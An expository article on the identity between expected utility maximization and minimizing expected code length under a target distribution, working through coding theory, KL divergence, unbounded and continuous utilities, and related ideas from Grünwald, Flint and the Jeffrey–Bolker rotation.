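# Expected utility maximization as code-length minimization and as inference

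## Code lengths, probabilities and utilities

Expected utility maximization is the standard formal account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility. Coding theory, a branch of information theory, studies how to write messages in as few binary digits (bits) as possible. Both took their modern form in the 1940s, and a short piece of algebra connects them. For any utility function on a finite set of outcomes, there is a probability distribution, and a code optimal for it, such that the option with the highest expected utility is also the one whose outcome takes the fewest bits to describe on average. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth (johnswentworth) used this result to propose that optimizing a system means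 reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in one particular code. Several older theories of planning, decision-making under limited resources, and the brain also rely on treating utility as the logarithm of a probability.

### Short codes for frequent outcomes

About 12 percent of the letters in normal English are E, and about 2 percent are W. Morse code gives E the shortest signal, a single dot, and uses longer signals for Q, X and Z. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon used the telegraph to introduce the idea that a sender who knows how often each message occurs can save time by using short signals for common messages.

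Morse code needs a third symbol besides the dot and the dash, a pause to show where each letter ends. Coding theorists avoid separators by using prefix codes, in which each outcome has a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, and no codeword is the beginning of another. Peter Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives 0, 10, 11 as an example and 0, 10, 01 as a counterexample, because 0 begins 01. This restriction doesn't require longer codewords, because for every code whose strings of codewords can be read in only one way, some prefix code has exactly the same lengths.

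Shannon's worked example has four letters, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that ignores the frequencies needs two bits (binary digits) per letter. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 need

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac18\cdot 3+\tfrac18\cdot 3=\tfrac74 \text{ bits}$$

on average, and no code does better. The lengths follow a rule. A has probability $2^{-1}$ and one digit, B has $2^{-2}$ and two digits, C and D have $2^{-3}$ and three. In general, write $x$ for an outcome, meaning one complete state of whatever part of the world is under discussion, whether a letter on a wire or a building site. A code optimal for the distribution $Q$ spends on $x$ the code length

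$$L(x)=-\log_2 Q(x).$$

Halving an outcome's probability adds one bit to its code length, and an outcome with probability 1 has length zero. All logarithms here are base 2, so lengths are in bits.

### Why lengths and probabilities correspond

The logarithm is there because short codewords are scarce. Once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword may begin with 0, so half of all binary strings are gone. A codeword of two digits uses up a quarter of the strings, and one of length $\ell$ uses up a share $2^{-\ell}$. The shares cannot come to more than the whole:

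$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)}\le 1.$$

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any whole-number lengths that satisfy it, a prefix code with those lengths exists. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh draw the inequality as a budget of height 1, in which a codeword of length $\ell$ takes up a height of $2^{-\ell}$.

Teemu Roos, in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, proves the first half with a random walk on a binary tree whose leaves are the codewords. The walk starts at the root and goes left (0) or right (1) at each fork with equal probability, so it reaches a codeword of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. It can end at only one codeword, because none lies on the way to another, so these probabilities add up to at most one. For the converse, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) cuts pieces of length $2^{-\ell}$ off the left of the interval from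 0 to 1. If the longest pieces come first, each piece holds exactly the binary fractions that begin with one particular string, which serves as the codeword. Lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 give the pieces from 0 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 3/4, from 3/4 to 7/8 and from 7/8 to 1. Their strings, 0, 10, 110 and 111, again form Shannon's code.

Roos's walk also turns a code into a distribution, where $Q(x)=2^{-L(x)}$ is the chance that the walk ends at the codeword for $x$. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) uses the same idea to sample outcomes with these probabilities by feeding random bits into the decoder. If the walk has some chance of missing every codeword, the probabilities add up to less than one, and dividing each by their sum corrects this. Conversely, any distribution $Q$ has a prefix code in which the length for $x$ is $-\log_2 Q(x)$, rounded up to a whole number. So a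 code and a distribution carry the same information, up to rounding, because each divides a total of one among the outcomes. This correspondence is common in machine learning. For instance, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses it to justify treating a measure of complexity as a prior probability.

Rounding to whole digits makes a considerable difference for a single outcome. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the ideal code length for heads is $-\log_2 \tfrac34\approx 0.415$ bits, but a code for single tosses uses one digit for either side, whatever the bias. Encoding many tosses together reduces the rounding per toss. Shannon's construction gives a whole sequence of probability $p$ fewer than $1-\log_2 p$ digits, so rounding adds less than one digit to the entire sequence. A thousand tosses of this coin then take fewer than 813 digits on average instead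 of 1,000. Grünwald drops the whole-number requirement and counts as a code length function any non-negative $L$ that satisfies the Kraft inequality, with infinite length for outcomes of probability zero. For a one-time decision, fractional bits are best treated as a unit of measurement, since no one will transmit the result.

### Paying for the wrong code

Suppose outcomes come from a distribution $P$ while the code is optimal for $Q$. The average number of bits is the expected code length, or cross-entropy:

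$$H(P,Q)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 Q(x).$$

When the code is optimal for $P$ itself, the same formula gives the entropy, $H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$. Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum of $\log_2 n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. What the sender pays on top of the entropy for having the wrong code is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\qquad H(P,Q)=H(P)+D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

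The equation on the right follows as soon as one splits the logarithm of the fraction. The part with content is that $D$ is never negative, which Grünwald presents as the information inequality. A proof takes one line. Since $\ln t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$,

$$-D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\le\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1\right)\le 0,$$

where the sums run over outcomes with $P(x)>0$, and equality holds only if $P$ and $Q$ agree. On average, then, the cheapest code for outcomes from $P$ is the code optimal for $P$.

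The biased coin makes a convenient check. Let it land heads with probability 3/4, and let the code be optimal for a coin with the opposite bias, so that heads costs 2 bits and tails 0.415. The expected code length is $\tfrac34\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 0.415\approx 1.60$ bits. Worked out separately, the entropy is $\tfrac34\cdot 0.415+\tfrac14\cdot 2\approx 0.81$ and the divergence is $\tfrac34\log_2 3+\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac13\approx 0.79$, which add up to the same 1.60. Some other pairings:

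| Chance of heads | Code optimal for heads at | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The second and third rows show that the divergence is not symmetric, at 0.19 bits in one direction and 0.21 bits in the other. In the last row, the code stays the same but the coin changes. A coin that always lands heads has an average code length of 0.42 bits, compared with 0.81 bits for the coin that the code suits best. This is consistent with the information inequality, which compares different codes for the same coin.

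Grünwald stresses that using a code does not commit anyone to a belief. A person may encode data with the code for $Q$ while having no idea what distribution produces the data, or whether there is one. Wentworth relies on this freedom. His $Q$ is a deliberately "wrong" model that describes the world as someone would like it to be, and the optimizer changes the world until the code for $Q$ describes it in few bits.

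### Utilities and what their numbers mean

Write $\theta$ for a choice and $P_\theta$ for the outcome distribution that results from it (Wentworth's $M_1(\theta)$). If $u(x)$ is the utility of outcome $x$, the expected utility of the choice is

$$\mathrm{EU}(\theta)=\sum_x P_\theta(x)\,u(x),$$

an average in which each utility counts in proportion to its probability. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines it in these terms for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The probabilities may be an agent's degrees of belief, the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, or objective chances. The formula is the same on each reading.

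The best-known argument for averaging utilities, rather than, say, considering only the worst case, rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They considered preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and laid down four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences are never circular. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. If it prefers one lottery to another, it still does after each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. An agent that meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes how philosophers use the theorem to argue that people should maximize expected utility. They argue that anyone who fails to do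 so violates a condition, and that anyone who violates a condition is disposed to make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than they could have been. The link to code lengths depends on neither step of this argument, because it takes the utility function as given.

It does need one feature of the numbers. To measure an agent's utilities, assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. An outcome in between has utility 0.7 if the agent would as soon have it for certain as take a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best and a 0.3 chance of the worst. The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. For any positive $a$ and any $b$,

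$$\sum_x P_\theta(x)\,\bigl(a\,u(x)+b\bigr)=a\,\mathrm{EU}(\theta)+b,$$

so $au+b$ ranks every choice just as $u$ does, and the two functions express the same preferences. Only ratios of utility differences survive the change. With utilities 0, 1 and 3, the upper gap is twice the lower one, and it is still twice as large after rescaling to 100, 105 and 115.

Transforming utilities in a way that preserves only their order can change an agent's choices. An even gamble between the outcomes at 0 and 3 averages 1.5 and beats getting the middle outcome for certain. If we replace the utilities with their square roots, the gamble averages about 0.87 and loses. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, therefore notes that averaging is feasible only for cardinal utility, in which the sizes of gaps matter as well as the order. He adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied this had any normative significance.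 A gap twice as wide reflects how an agent gambles and need not mean twice the benefit.

Code lengths cannot be shifted and rescaled freely, as utilities can. Subtracting one bit from every length in Shannon's four-letter code raises the Kraft sum to 2, above the limit of 1, so no uniquely decodable code has those lengths. Adding one bit to each lowers the sum to 1/2, which leaves half of the allowed total unused. Because the unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, they can be chosen to meet the constraint on code lengths. For any positive scale $\alpha$, which converts units of utility into bits, the target model $Q_u(x)=2^{\alpha u(x)}/Z$ is a probability distribution, where $Z$ is the sum of $2^{\alpha u(x)}$ over all outcomes.

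Utility can therefore be written as log-probability, which may be a discovery about optimization or only a change of notation. Wentworth concedes that a reader who finds the idea trivial has probably understood it, though he also hopes to build better foundations for a theory of agents on it. A commenter on his post, localdeity, objected that the claim is either wrong in general or true only in a degenerate sense that cannot imply much. One reason for suspicion is that every utility function on a finite set of outcomes has a target model, so the identity alone rules out no preferences that expected utility theory allows. Any discovery must lie in what code lengths have and utilities lack, namely a fixed zero, an absolute unit, and a division into entropy and divergence. Even the unit is open to doubt, because the number of bits depends on $\alpha$, which an agent's preferences do not determine.

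## The identity, its proof and its conditions

The correspondence between utility functions and probability distributions runs both ways, and one direction takes a single line. Let $Q$ be any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability, and set $u(x)=\log_2 Q(x)$. Each outcome's utility is then its code length with the sign reversed, so

$$\mathrm{EU}(\theta)=\sum_x P_\theta(x)\log_2 Q(x)=-H(P_\theta,Q),$$

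and the choice with the highest expected utility is the choice with the shortest expected code length. Shannon's four-letter code, for example, corresponds to utilities of −1, −2, −3 and −3 for A, B, C and D.

The other direction starts from a utility function and leads to the target model $Q_u(x)=2^{\alpha u(x)}/Z$. Wentworth finds it by looking for a positive $\alpha$ and a constant $\beta$ that make $\alpha u(x)+\beta$ the logarithm of a probability. The numbers $2^{\alpha u(x)+\beta}$ are positive whatever the constants, so they only have to add up to one, and $\beta=-\log_2 Z$ ensures that they do. The code lengths are therefore

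$$L(x)=-\log_2 Q_u(x)=\log_2 Z-\alpha u(x).$$

Averaging the lengths over the outcomes of a choice gives the identity:

$$H(P_\theta,Q_u)=\sum_x P_\theta(x)\bigl(\log_2 Z-\alpha u(x)\bigr)=\log_2 Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}(\theta).$$

The last step uses only the fact that the probabilities $P_\theta(x)$ add up to one. (Wentworth writes the algebra with natural logarithms, which measure length in nats of about 1.44 bits each.)

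$Z$ can't affect the choice, because it is a sum over all outcomes and $\theta$ doesn't appear in it. When we compare two choices, it cancels:

$$H(P_\theta,Q_u)-H(P_{\theta'},Q_u)=-\alpha\,\bigl(\mathrm{EU}(\theta)-\mathrm{EU}(\theta')\bigr).$$

So the two criteria rank all the choices in the same order. An option that falls one util (one unit of utility) short of the best has an expected code length $\alpha$ bits longer. Machine learning relies on a similar cancellation. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) treats a network's training loss as the negative log-probability of its parameters given the data. Minimizing the loss finds the most probable parameters because the term the loss leaves out is the same for all of them.

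The two directions undo each other. Adding 3 to the utilities from Shannon's code gives 2, 1, 0 and 0 and changes no preference. With $\alpha=1$, $Z$ is 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8, so the target model is again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

If three outcomes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and $\alpha=1$, then $Z=1+2+4=7$. The target model gives the outcomes probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so their code lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the code by one bit. An even gamble between $a$ and $c$ has an expected utility of 1 and an expected code length of $\tfrac12(2.81+0.81)=1.81$ bits, both the same as for $b$ with certainty.

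### One target model for each scale

Any positive $\alpha$ would have worked, so each utility function has a whole family of target models. Wentworth notes that one can move between them by raising every probability to the same power and normalizing again. With $\alpha=2$ the three outcomes get probabilities 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, all three probabilities approach 1/3, and as it grows, almost all the probability goes to $c$. The expected code lengths change with $\alpha$, but the order of the options stays the same:

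| Option | Expected utility | Bits at α = 1/2 | Bits at α = 1 | Bits at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ for certain | 0 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 4.39 |
| $b$ for certain | 1 | 1.64 | 1.81 | 2.39 |
| $a$ or $c$, even chances | 1 | 1.64 | 1.81 | 2.39 |
| $b$ with chance 1/4, $c$ with 3/4 | 1.75 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| $c$ for certain | 2 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

No distribution outside this family reproduces the agent's preferences among all lotteries. If expected code length under $Q$ ranks all lotteries as expected utility does, then $\log_2 Q$ is a utility function for those preferences. Utility functions for the same preferences differ only in unit and zero point, so $\log_2 Q$ equals $\alpha u+\beta$ for some positive $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is fixed because $Q$ must sum to one. If the agent chooses among only a few lotteries, other distributions may also work, because they need to rank only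 those lotteries correctly.

### What the proof requires

The averaging step needs only a distribution over outcomes, $P_\theta$, and it doesn't matter how that distribution is obtained. Wentworth points out that his formulation covers both evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the news that the agent chose $\theta$. Causal decision theory uses the probability of each outcome if someone set the choice to $\theta$ from outside and left its causes alone. These distributions can differ a great deal. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, news that a patient received it suggests a poor recovery, even if giving the drug to any particular patient would help. If the two theories recommend different choices, they still do after the translation into code lengths.

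The code must be the same for every option, so the sum in $Z$ must run over every outcome that any option could produce. Suppose instead that each option had its own code, covering only the outcomes it could produce. An option that leads to $a$ for certain would then take zero bits, because its code would cover only one outcome. An even chance of $b$ or $c$ would take about 1.08 bits on average and look worse, although its expected utility is 1.5 and that of $a$ is 0.

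Utility must also depend on the outcome alone. A person who enjoys suspense might prefer an even gamble between $a$ and $c$ to either of them for certain. No average of two utilities exceeds both, so no utility function on these outcomes, and no code, matches that preference. To match it, the description of the outcome has to include the suspense, which makes "$c$ after a gamble" a different outcome from "$c$ for certain".

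The formula can represent an infinitely bad outcome by giving it probability zero and infinite code length, but any option with a nonzero chance of that outcome has infinite expected code length. An agent that ranks options this way violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that some mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as any given outcome ranked between them. The formula cannot represent an infinitely good outcome, because it would make $Z$ infinite.

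The identity is exact only for ideal, fractional code lengths. In the running example, rounding up preserves the differences between lengths, since 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 become 3, 2 and 1. But with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, the ideal lengths are 2.54, 1.54 and 1.04, which round up to 3, 2 and 2, so the two better outcomes get the same length. Rounding adds less than one digit to any expected length, so it can't reverse the order of two options whose expected utilities differ by $1/\alpha$ or more.

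### Short codes for intricate outcomes

An optimizer can reduce description length without preferring simple things, because the code can assign long codewords to simple things. Sonata Green, in a comment on Wentworth's post, asked about someone who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, to keep pigeons in. Each hole makes the wall more complicated, because $n+1$ holes can be arranged in more ways than $n$. Wentworth replied that the code should assign very long codewords to smooth walls. Walls with holes also need long codewords because there are so many of them, but smooth walls can have even longer ones.

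Suppose a wall has ten sites, each either smooth or cut into a cubbyhole of one of 16 shapes. Each cubbyhole is worth one util, whatever its shape. With $\alpha=1$, a site contributes $1+16\cdot 2=33$ to the sum, so a smooth site takes $\log_2 33\approx 5.04$ bits and a cubbyhole takes 4.04. The blank wall therefore takes 50.4 bits, while each of the $2^{40}$ walls with ten cubbyholes takes 40.4. An ordinary image format would instead store the blank wall in far less space than a wall full of cubbyholes. A code that gives all $2^{40}$ walls with ten cubbyholes the same length needs at least 40 bits for each, so 40.4 is close to the minimum.

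Green's next objection applies even when each number of holes counts as a single outcome. If more holes are always better, each additional hole must shorten the codeword. Lengths are non-negative whole numbers, so if the blank wall has a codeword of 50 bits, at most 50 further improvements are possible. Fractional lengths allow more improvements, but still only finitely many. By the Kraft inequality, at most $2^{50}$ outcomes can have lengths of 50 bits or less, so at most $2^{50}$ can be better than the blank wall. In any proper code, only finitely many outcomes are better than a given one.

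### Unbounded utility

Daniel Kokotajlo had already raised the general difficulty in the comments on Wentworth's post. Typical utility functions, such as pleasure minus pain or the number of paperclips, have no upper or lower limit. Code lengths can't go below zero, so an agent that minimizes bits has a best possible state of the world. He argued that a classical hedonistic utilitarian recognizes no such state, because for any world there is another that is a zillion times better.

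Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more utility is a bigger world, which takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimized it. If only 10 paperclips are possible, the unoptimized world might take 100 bits and the perfect one 1 bit. If $10^{100}$ are possible, the unoptimized world takes perhaps $10^{101}$ bits and the perfect one still takes 1. The formula confirms this pattern. Let each paperclip be worth one util, up to a maximum of $N$. Then

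$$Z_N=\sum_{n=0}^{N}2^{\alpha n}=\frac{2^{\alpha(N+1)}-1}{2^{\alpha}-1},$$

which for $\alpha=1$ is $2^{N+1}-1$. With $N=10$, a world without paperclips takes about 11 bits and a world with ten takes about 1. With $N=1000$, the figures are 1,001 bits for none and 1 bit for a thousand.

But the code length for any particular number of paperclips increases as $N$ grows. Five paperclips take 6 bits when the maximum is 10 and 996 bits when it is 1,000. In the limit, $Z_N$ diverges, every number of paperclips has probability zero, and every code length is infinite. Wentworth explains that very negative utilities don't cause this problem, because exponentiating them gives probabilities close to zero. $Z$ can also diverge when utility is bounded. If every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1, $Z$ is an infinite sum of equal terms.

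His solution is to keep only the differences between code lengths. Five paperclips take two bits more than seven whether the maximum is 10, 1,000 or any other number that is at least seven. The infinite part, $\log_2 Z_N$, is the same for all outcomes, so it can serve as the reference point, which gives $n$ paperclips the relative length $-\alpha n$. In effect this leaves the distribution unnormalized. Statisticians call a distribution that can't be normalized improper, and Wentworth notes that Bayesians know how to handle such distributions in most cases.

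This answers Kokotajlo's objection as far as preferences go, because the relative lengths rank outcomes correctly, but the objection still holds as a claim about codes. The relative lengths are negative, so no code has them, and $-\alpha n$ is just the original utility with its sign reversed and its unit changed. Code lengths, unlike utilities, have a fixed zero, but taking the limit removes it. Using differences also doesn't help with a gamble such as the St Petersburg lottery, which pays $2^k$ paperclips with probability $2^{-k}$ for $k=1,2,3,\ldots$. Its expected utility is infinite, and so is that of a second lottery that pays one more paperclip in every case, so the difference between the two expected utilities is undefined.

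A target model can exist even when the set of outcomes is infinite. If each breakage lowers utility by one util and there is no limit to the number of breakages, then with $\alpha=1$ the sum $Z$ is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, and the target model is a proper distribution. On a finite set every positive $\alpha$ gives a target model, but on an infinite set whether one exists can depend on $\alpha$. For example, if outcomes have ranks $n=1,2,3,\dots$ and utilities $-\log_2 n$, then $Z$ is the sum of $n^{-\alpha}$, which is finite for $\alpha$ above 1 and infinite otherwise.

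### Continuous outcomes

Quantities such as length and temperature raise a related problem, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. A code can instead specify it to precision $\delta$. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the optimal code length, to within one bit, as $-\log_2 q(x)-\log_2\delta$, where $q$ is the probability density. The second term grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks, but it is the same for every outcome, so it can be dropped when comparing outcomes. Wentworth compares it to the infinite part of the paperclip code, which he also drops.

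A carpenter wants to cut a shelf to a certain length and assigns utility $-x^2$ to a shelf that is $x$ centimetres off. With $\alpha=1$, the target density is proportional to $2^{-x^2}$, a bell curve. If the error is recorded to the nearest millimetre, a perfect shelf takes about 4.4 bits to encode and a shelf one centimetre off takes about 5.4. To the nearest tenth of a millimetre, they take about 7.7 and 8.7.

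The precision has to mean the same thing for every outcome. Suppose someone is indifferent among square rooms with sides from one to two metres. The target density over side length is then flat, and all rooms cost the same number of bits to a given precision in length. But if the code specifies floor area to a fixed precision, the largest room takes one bit more than the smallest, because the same step in area corresponds to half as large a step in side length for the largest room. The person would seem to prefer small rooms. A continuous target model therefore needs a reference measure, which is a rule for which ranges of outcomes count as equally large. The density and the code have to use the same one. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) makes the corresponding assumption in statistics by defining all densities relative to a common measure. It also notes that the logarithmic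 loss may then have no upper or lower bound. Densities can exceed 1, so $-\log_2 q(x)$ on its own can be negative and is not a code length.

### Comparison with the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

Adele Lopez commented that Wentworth's post gives an intuitive explanation of the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, which reinterprets beliefs as utilities and vice versa. The moderator habryka, who added the post to the forum's curated list, also saw a relation, though the new idea felt somewhat independent to him. Alex Mennen didn't see the connection.

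The rotation belongs to the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent chooses which proposition to make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the outcomes compatible with it, weighted by the agent's beliefs. An outcome's shouldness is its probability multiplied by its utility. Probability and shouldness both add up over outcomes, so a proposition's desirability is its total shouldness divided by its total probability. On a graph with probability on the horizontal axis and shouldness on the vertical, each proposition is an arrow from the origin whose slope is its desirability. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle keeps their slopes in order, as long as none passes the vertical. The new coordinates then describe the same preferences with different beliefs and different utilities.

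For instance, suppose an agent considers $a$, $b$ and $c$ equally likely, with utilities 0, 1 and 2. A suitable rotation, followed by rescaling, turns this agent into one with beliefs 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 and utilities 1/4, 5/3 and 9/2. The original agent is indifferent between making $b$ true and making $a$ or $c$ true, since both have a desirability of 1. The rotated agent is also indifferent, since both have a desirability of 5/3.

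Mennen was doubtful because shouldness starts from the agent's probabilities and multiplies them by utility, while Wentworth turns utility into a distribution without referring to beliefs. The example supports him. If the agent's beliefs change from equal thirds to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shouldness of the outcomes changes from 0, 1/3 and 2/3 to 0, 0.3 and 0.4, but the target model stays at 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The rotation also changes the agent's beliefs, whereas the identity leaves $P_\theta$ unchanged.

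### Earlier forms of the conversion

Grünwald had used the same algebra more than twenty years before Wentworth's post. In his 1998 thesis, *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Reasoning under Uncertainty*, he wanted to compare hypotheses by adding the bits needed to state each one to the bits needed to correct its errors. Many hypotheses, such as a curve through data points, come with a measure of error but no probabilities. For a hypothesis $H$ that predicts $y$ from $x$ with error $\mathrm{ER}(y|H,x)$, he defined

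$$P(y\,|\,H,\beta,x)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{ER}(y|H,x)}}{Z_H(\beta)},$$

so that the code length in nats is $\beta$ times the error plus $\ln Z_H(\beta)$. (His $\beta$ is a scale like $\alpha$, not the additive constant in Wentworth's derivation.) If one replaces the error with negative utility, this is the target model. He called the procedure entropification and allowed only those values of $\beta$ for which $Z_H(\beta)$ is finite.

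In Grünwald's formula, the data are fixed and choosing another hypothesis changes the code, so the normalizing constant may change too. With some error functions, a hypothesis that makes larger errors can therefore give a shorter code because its constant is smaller. To avoid this, Grünwald singled out "simple" error functions, such as squared error and the number of wrong answers, for which the constant is the same for every hypothesis. With these and a positive $\beta$, the hypothesis with the smallest error also gives the shortest code for the data. Wentworth's version needs no such restriction, because the choice changes the world while the code stays fixed.

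Grünwald can also estimate the scale $\beta$ from data. If a classifier is wrong 10 percent of the time, the best-fitting $\beta$ is $\ln 9$, and each wrong answer takes 3.17 bits more to encode than a right one. An agent's preferences provide no comparable way to estimate $\alpha$. Grünwald did not claim to have invented the exponential formula. He noted that it was common in statistical mechanics, where the error is an energy and $\beta$ is the inverse of a temperature, although as far as he knew physicists did not treat the temperature as something to estimate from data.

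Decision analysts also turn utilities into probabilities without using logarithms. In the target-based approach of Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi, and of Robert Bordley and LiCalzi, the utility of an outcome is the probability that it meets an uncertain target. For example, if the utilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are rescaled to 0, 1/2 and 1, the target could be equally likely to be "at least $b$" or "$c$". Then $a$ never meets the target, $b$ meets it half the time and $c$ always does. Provided the target is independent of the choice, the expected utility of any option is its probability of meeting the target. An even gamble between $a$ and $c$ meets it half the time, as does $b$ for certain. As in Wentworth's approach, a distribution can represent an agent's goal, but here it describes the target, and expected utility is a probability rather than an average code length.

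## Optimizing as making the world fit a model

Wentworth uses a building site to illustrate the idea that an optimizer changes the world so that it takes few bits to describe in the target model's code. He takes the example from *The ground of optimization*, an essay in which Alex Flint asks what a computer program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house.

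### From lumber to a house

Flint's answer is that both form an optimizing system. Such a system tends to evolve from any of a broad set of configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by moving an estimate $x$ downhill on $(x^2-2)^2$ in small steps. If someone overwrites the estimate with another moderate positive number mid-run, the program still arrives at 1.414. For the house, Flint imagines workers, food, materials and a blueprint sealed in a chamber. If a visitor removes a few walls at night, the workers replace them the next day, so the house is delayed but still gets built. A satellite has no such tendency, since it stays on its new orbit after a nudge.

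Flint's definition doesn't require any part of the system to be the optimizer. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimizing system, and so does a growing tree. Flint focuses mainly on which disturbances a system can recover from, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier definition is based on how improbable the final state was.

Wentworth replaces the target set with a code. Suppose the building site has 1,024 distinguishable states, and 4 of them contain the finished house. Take a model that gives each of these 4 a probability of 1/8 and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 1,020 states. Its code uses 3 bits for a state with a house and about 11 bits for a state without one. By building the house, the workers shorten the site's code length from about 11 bits to 3. Moving the lumber ten feet to the left leaves the length at about 11 bits. If someone pulls out a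 wall of the finished house, the length goes back to about 11 bits until the workers repair it. If a finished house has a utility of one and every other state has a utility of zero, the scale $\alpha$ is about 8.

Unlike a target set, a code can also grade outcomes. Half-built houses can have codewords of intermediate length, and a good house can have a shorter codeword than a poor one. The code needs to cover only the part of the world that someone is optimizing. A commenter, tailcalled, gave the example of a badly written algorithm that wastes a server's time. Speeding up the algorithm frees the server for many unforeseen tasks, which seems to make the server's state harder to describe. Wentworth replied that in this case one should compress the running time, not the whole system.

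His formal definition treats an optimizer as something that takes a parameter value $\theta$ and returns a value $\theta'$ with

$$H(P_{\theta'},Q_u)\le H(P_\theta,Q_u),$$

where equality holds only if $\theta$ was already the best value. It should do this from many different starting values, which is Wentworth's version of Flint's robustness. As with Flint, there need not be a separate optimizer, because $\theta$ can simply be the state of a physical system that changes over time. Neither distribution has to be in anyone's head, either. $P_\theta$ is an outside observer's model of the world, and $Q_u$ describes the direction in which the world is moving. The definition is stricter than Flint's in one respect, because every step has to shorten the code. A ball that overshoots the bottom of the valley and climbs the far side fails the inequality for a moment, although it ends up in the right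 place.

### Fitting the world or fitting the model

In a review of Wentworth's post, Leon Lang compared optimization to generative modeling in reverse. Training a generative model of images or text means adjusting the model $Q$ to reduce the expected code length $H(P,Q)$ of data from a fixed distribution $P$, whereas an optimizer keeps $Q$ fixed and adjusts $P$.

This exchange of roles matters because $H(P,Q)=H(P)+D(P\,\|\,Q)$. When $Q$ varies, the entropy $H(P)$ is constant, so minimizing code length also minimizes the KL divergence, and the best $Q$ is $P$ itself. When $P$ varies, its entropy varies too, so Wentworth reads the objective as two tasks, making the outcome more predictable and bringing its distribution close to the target model. The post prints the divergence with its arguments reversed, as Lang suspected. In the printed order, every option that rules out some outcome would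 be infinitely far from the target model.

Take again the outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$ with utilities 0, 1 and 2 and the target model 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7:

| Option | Expected utility | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ for certain | 0 | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| $b$ for certain | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| $a$ or $c$, even chances | 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Reproduce the target model | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |
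| $c$ for certain | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Someone who took "make the world look like the model" literally would choose the fourth option, a lottery that gives $a$ one time in seven, whereas an expected utility maximizer takes $c$ for certain. The third option is a bigger problem for the literal reading, because an even chance of the best and the worst outcome diverges from the target model exactly as much as the best outcome for certain.

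Expected code length is a weighted average of fixed lengths, so no lottery can do better than its best prize. KL divergence subtracts the entropy from this average and so favors spreading the probability around. A commenter whose account no longer exists objected to Wentworth that an optimizer able to bring about any distribution would make the best outcome certain. Entropy would then be zero, and expected code length and entropy would never have to be balanced against each other. Wentworth agreed that he had no balance in mind, but added that the divergence determines which outcome becomes certain. The table supports this, since the three sure things all have zero entropy and their divergences put them in the right order.

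### Splitting an outcome

The target model also depends on how finely one describes the world. Suppose $a$ turns out to cover eight states, all equally bad. The sum $Z$ rises from 7 to 14, and the target model gives 8/14 to the eight versions of $a$ together, 2/14 to $b$ and 4/14 to $c$. Reproducing this model yields an expected utility of 0.71, half of what it was. The maximizer's choice stays the same, because every code length has gone up by exactly one bit and choosing $c$ for certain still gives the shortest expected code length.

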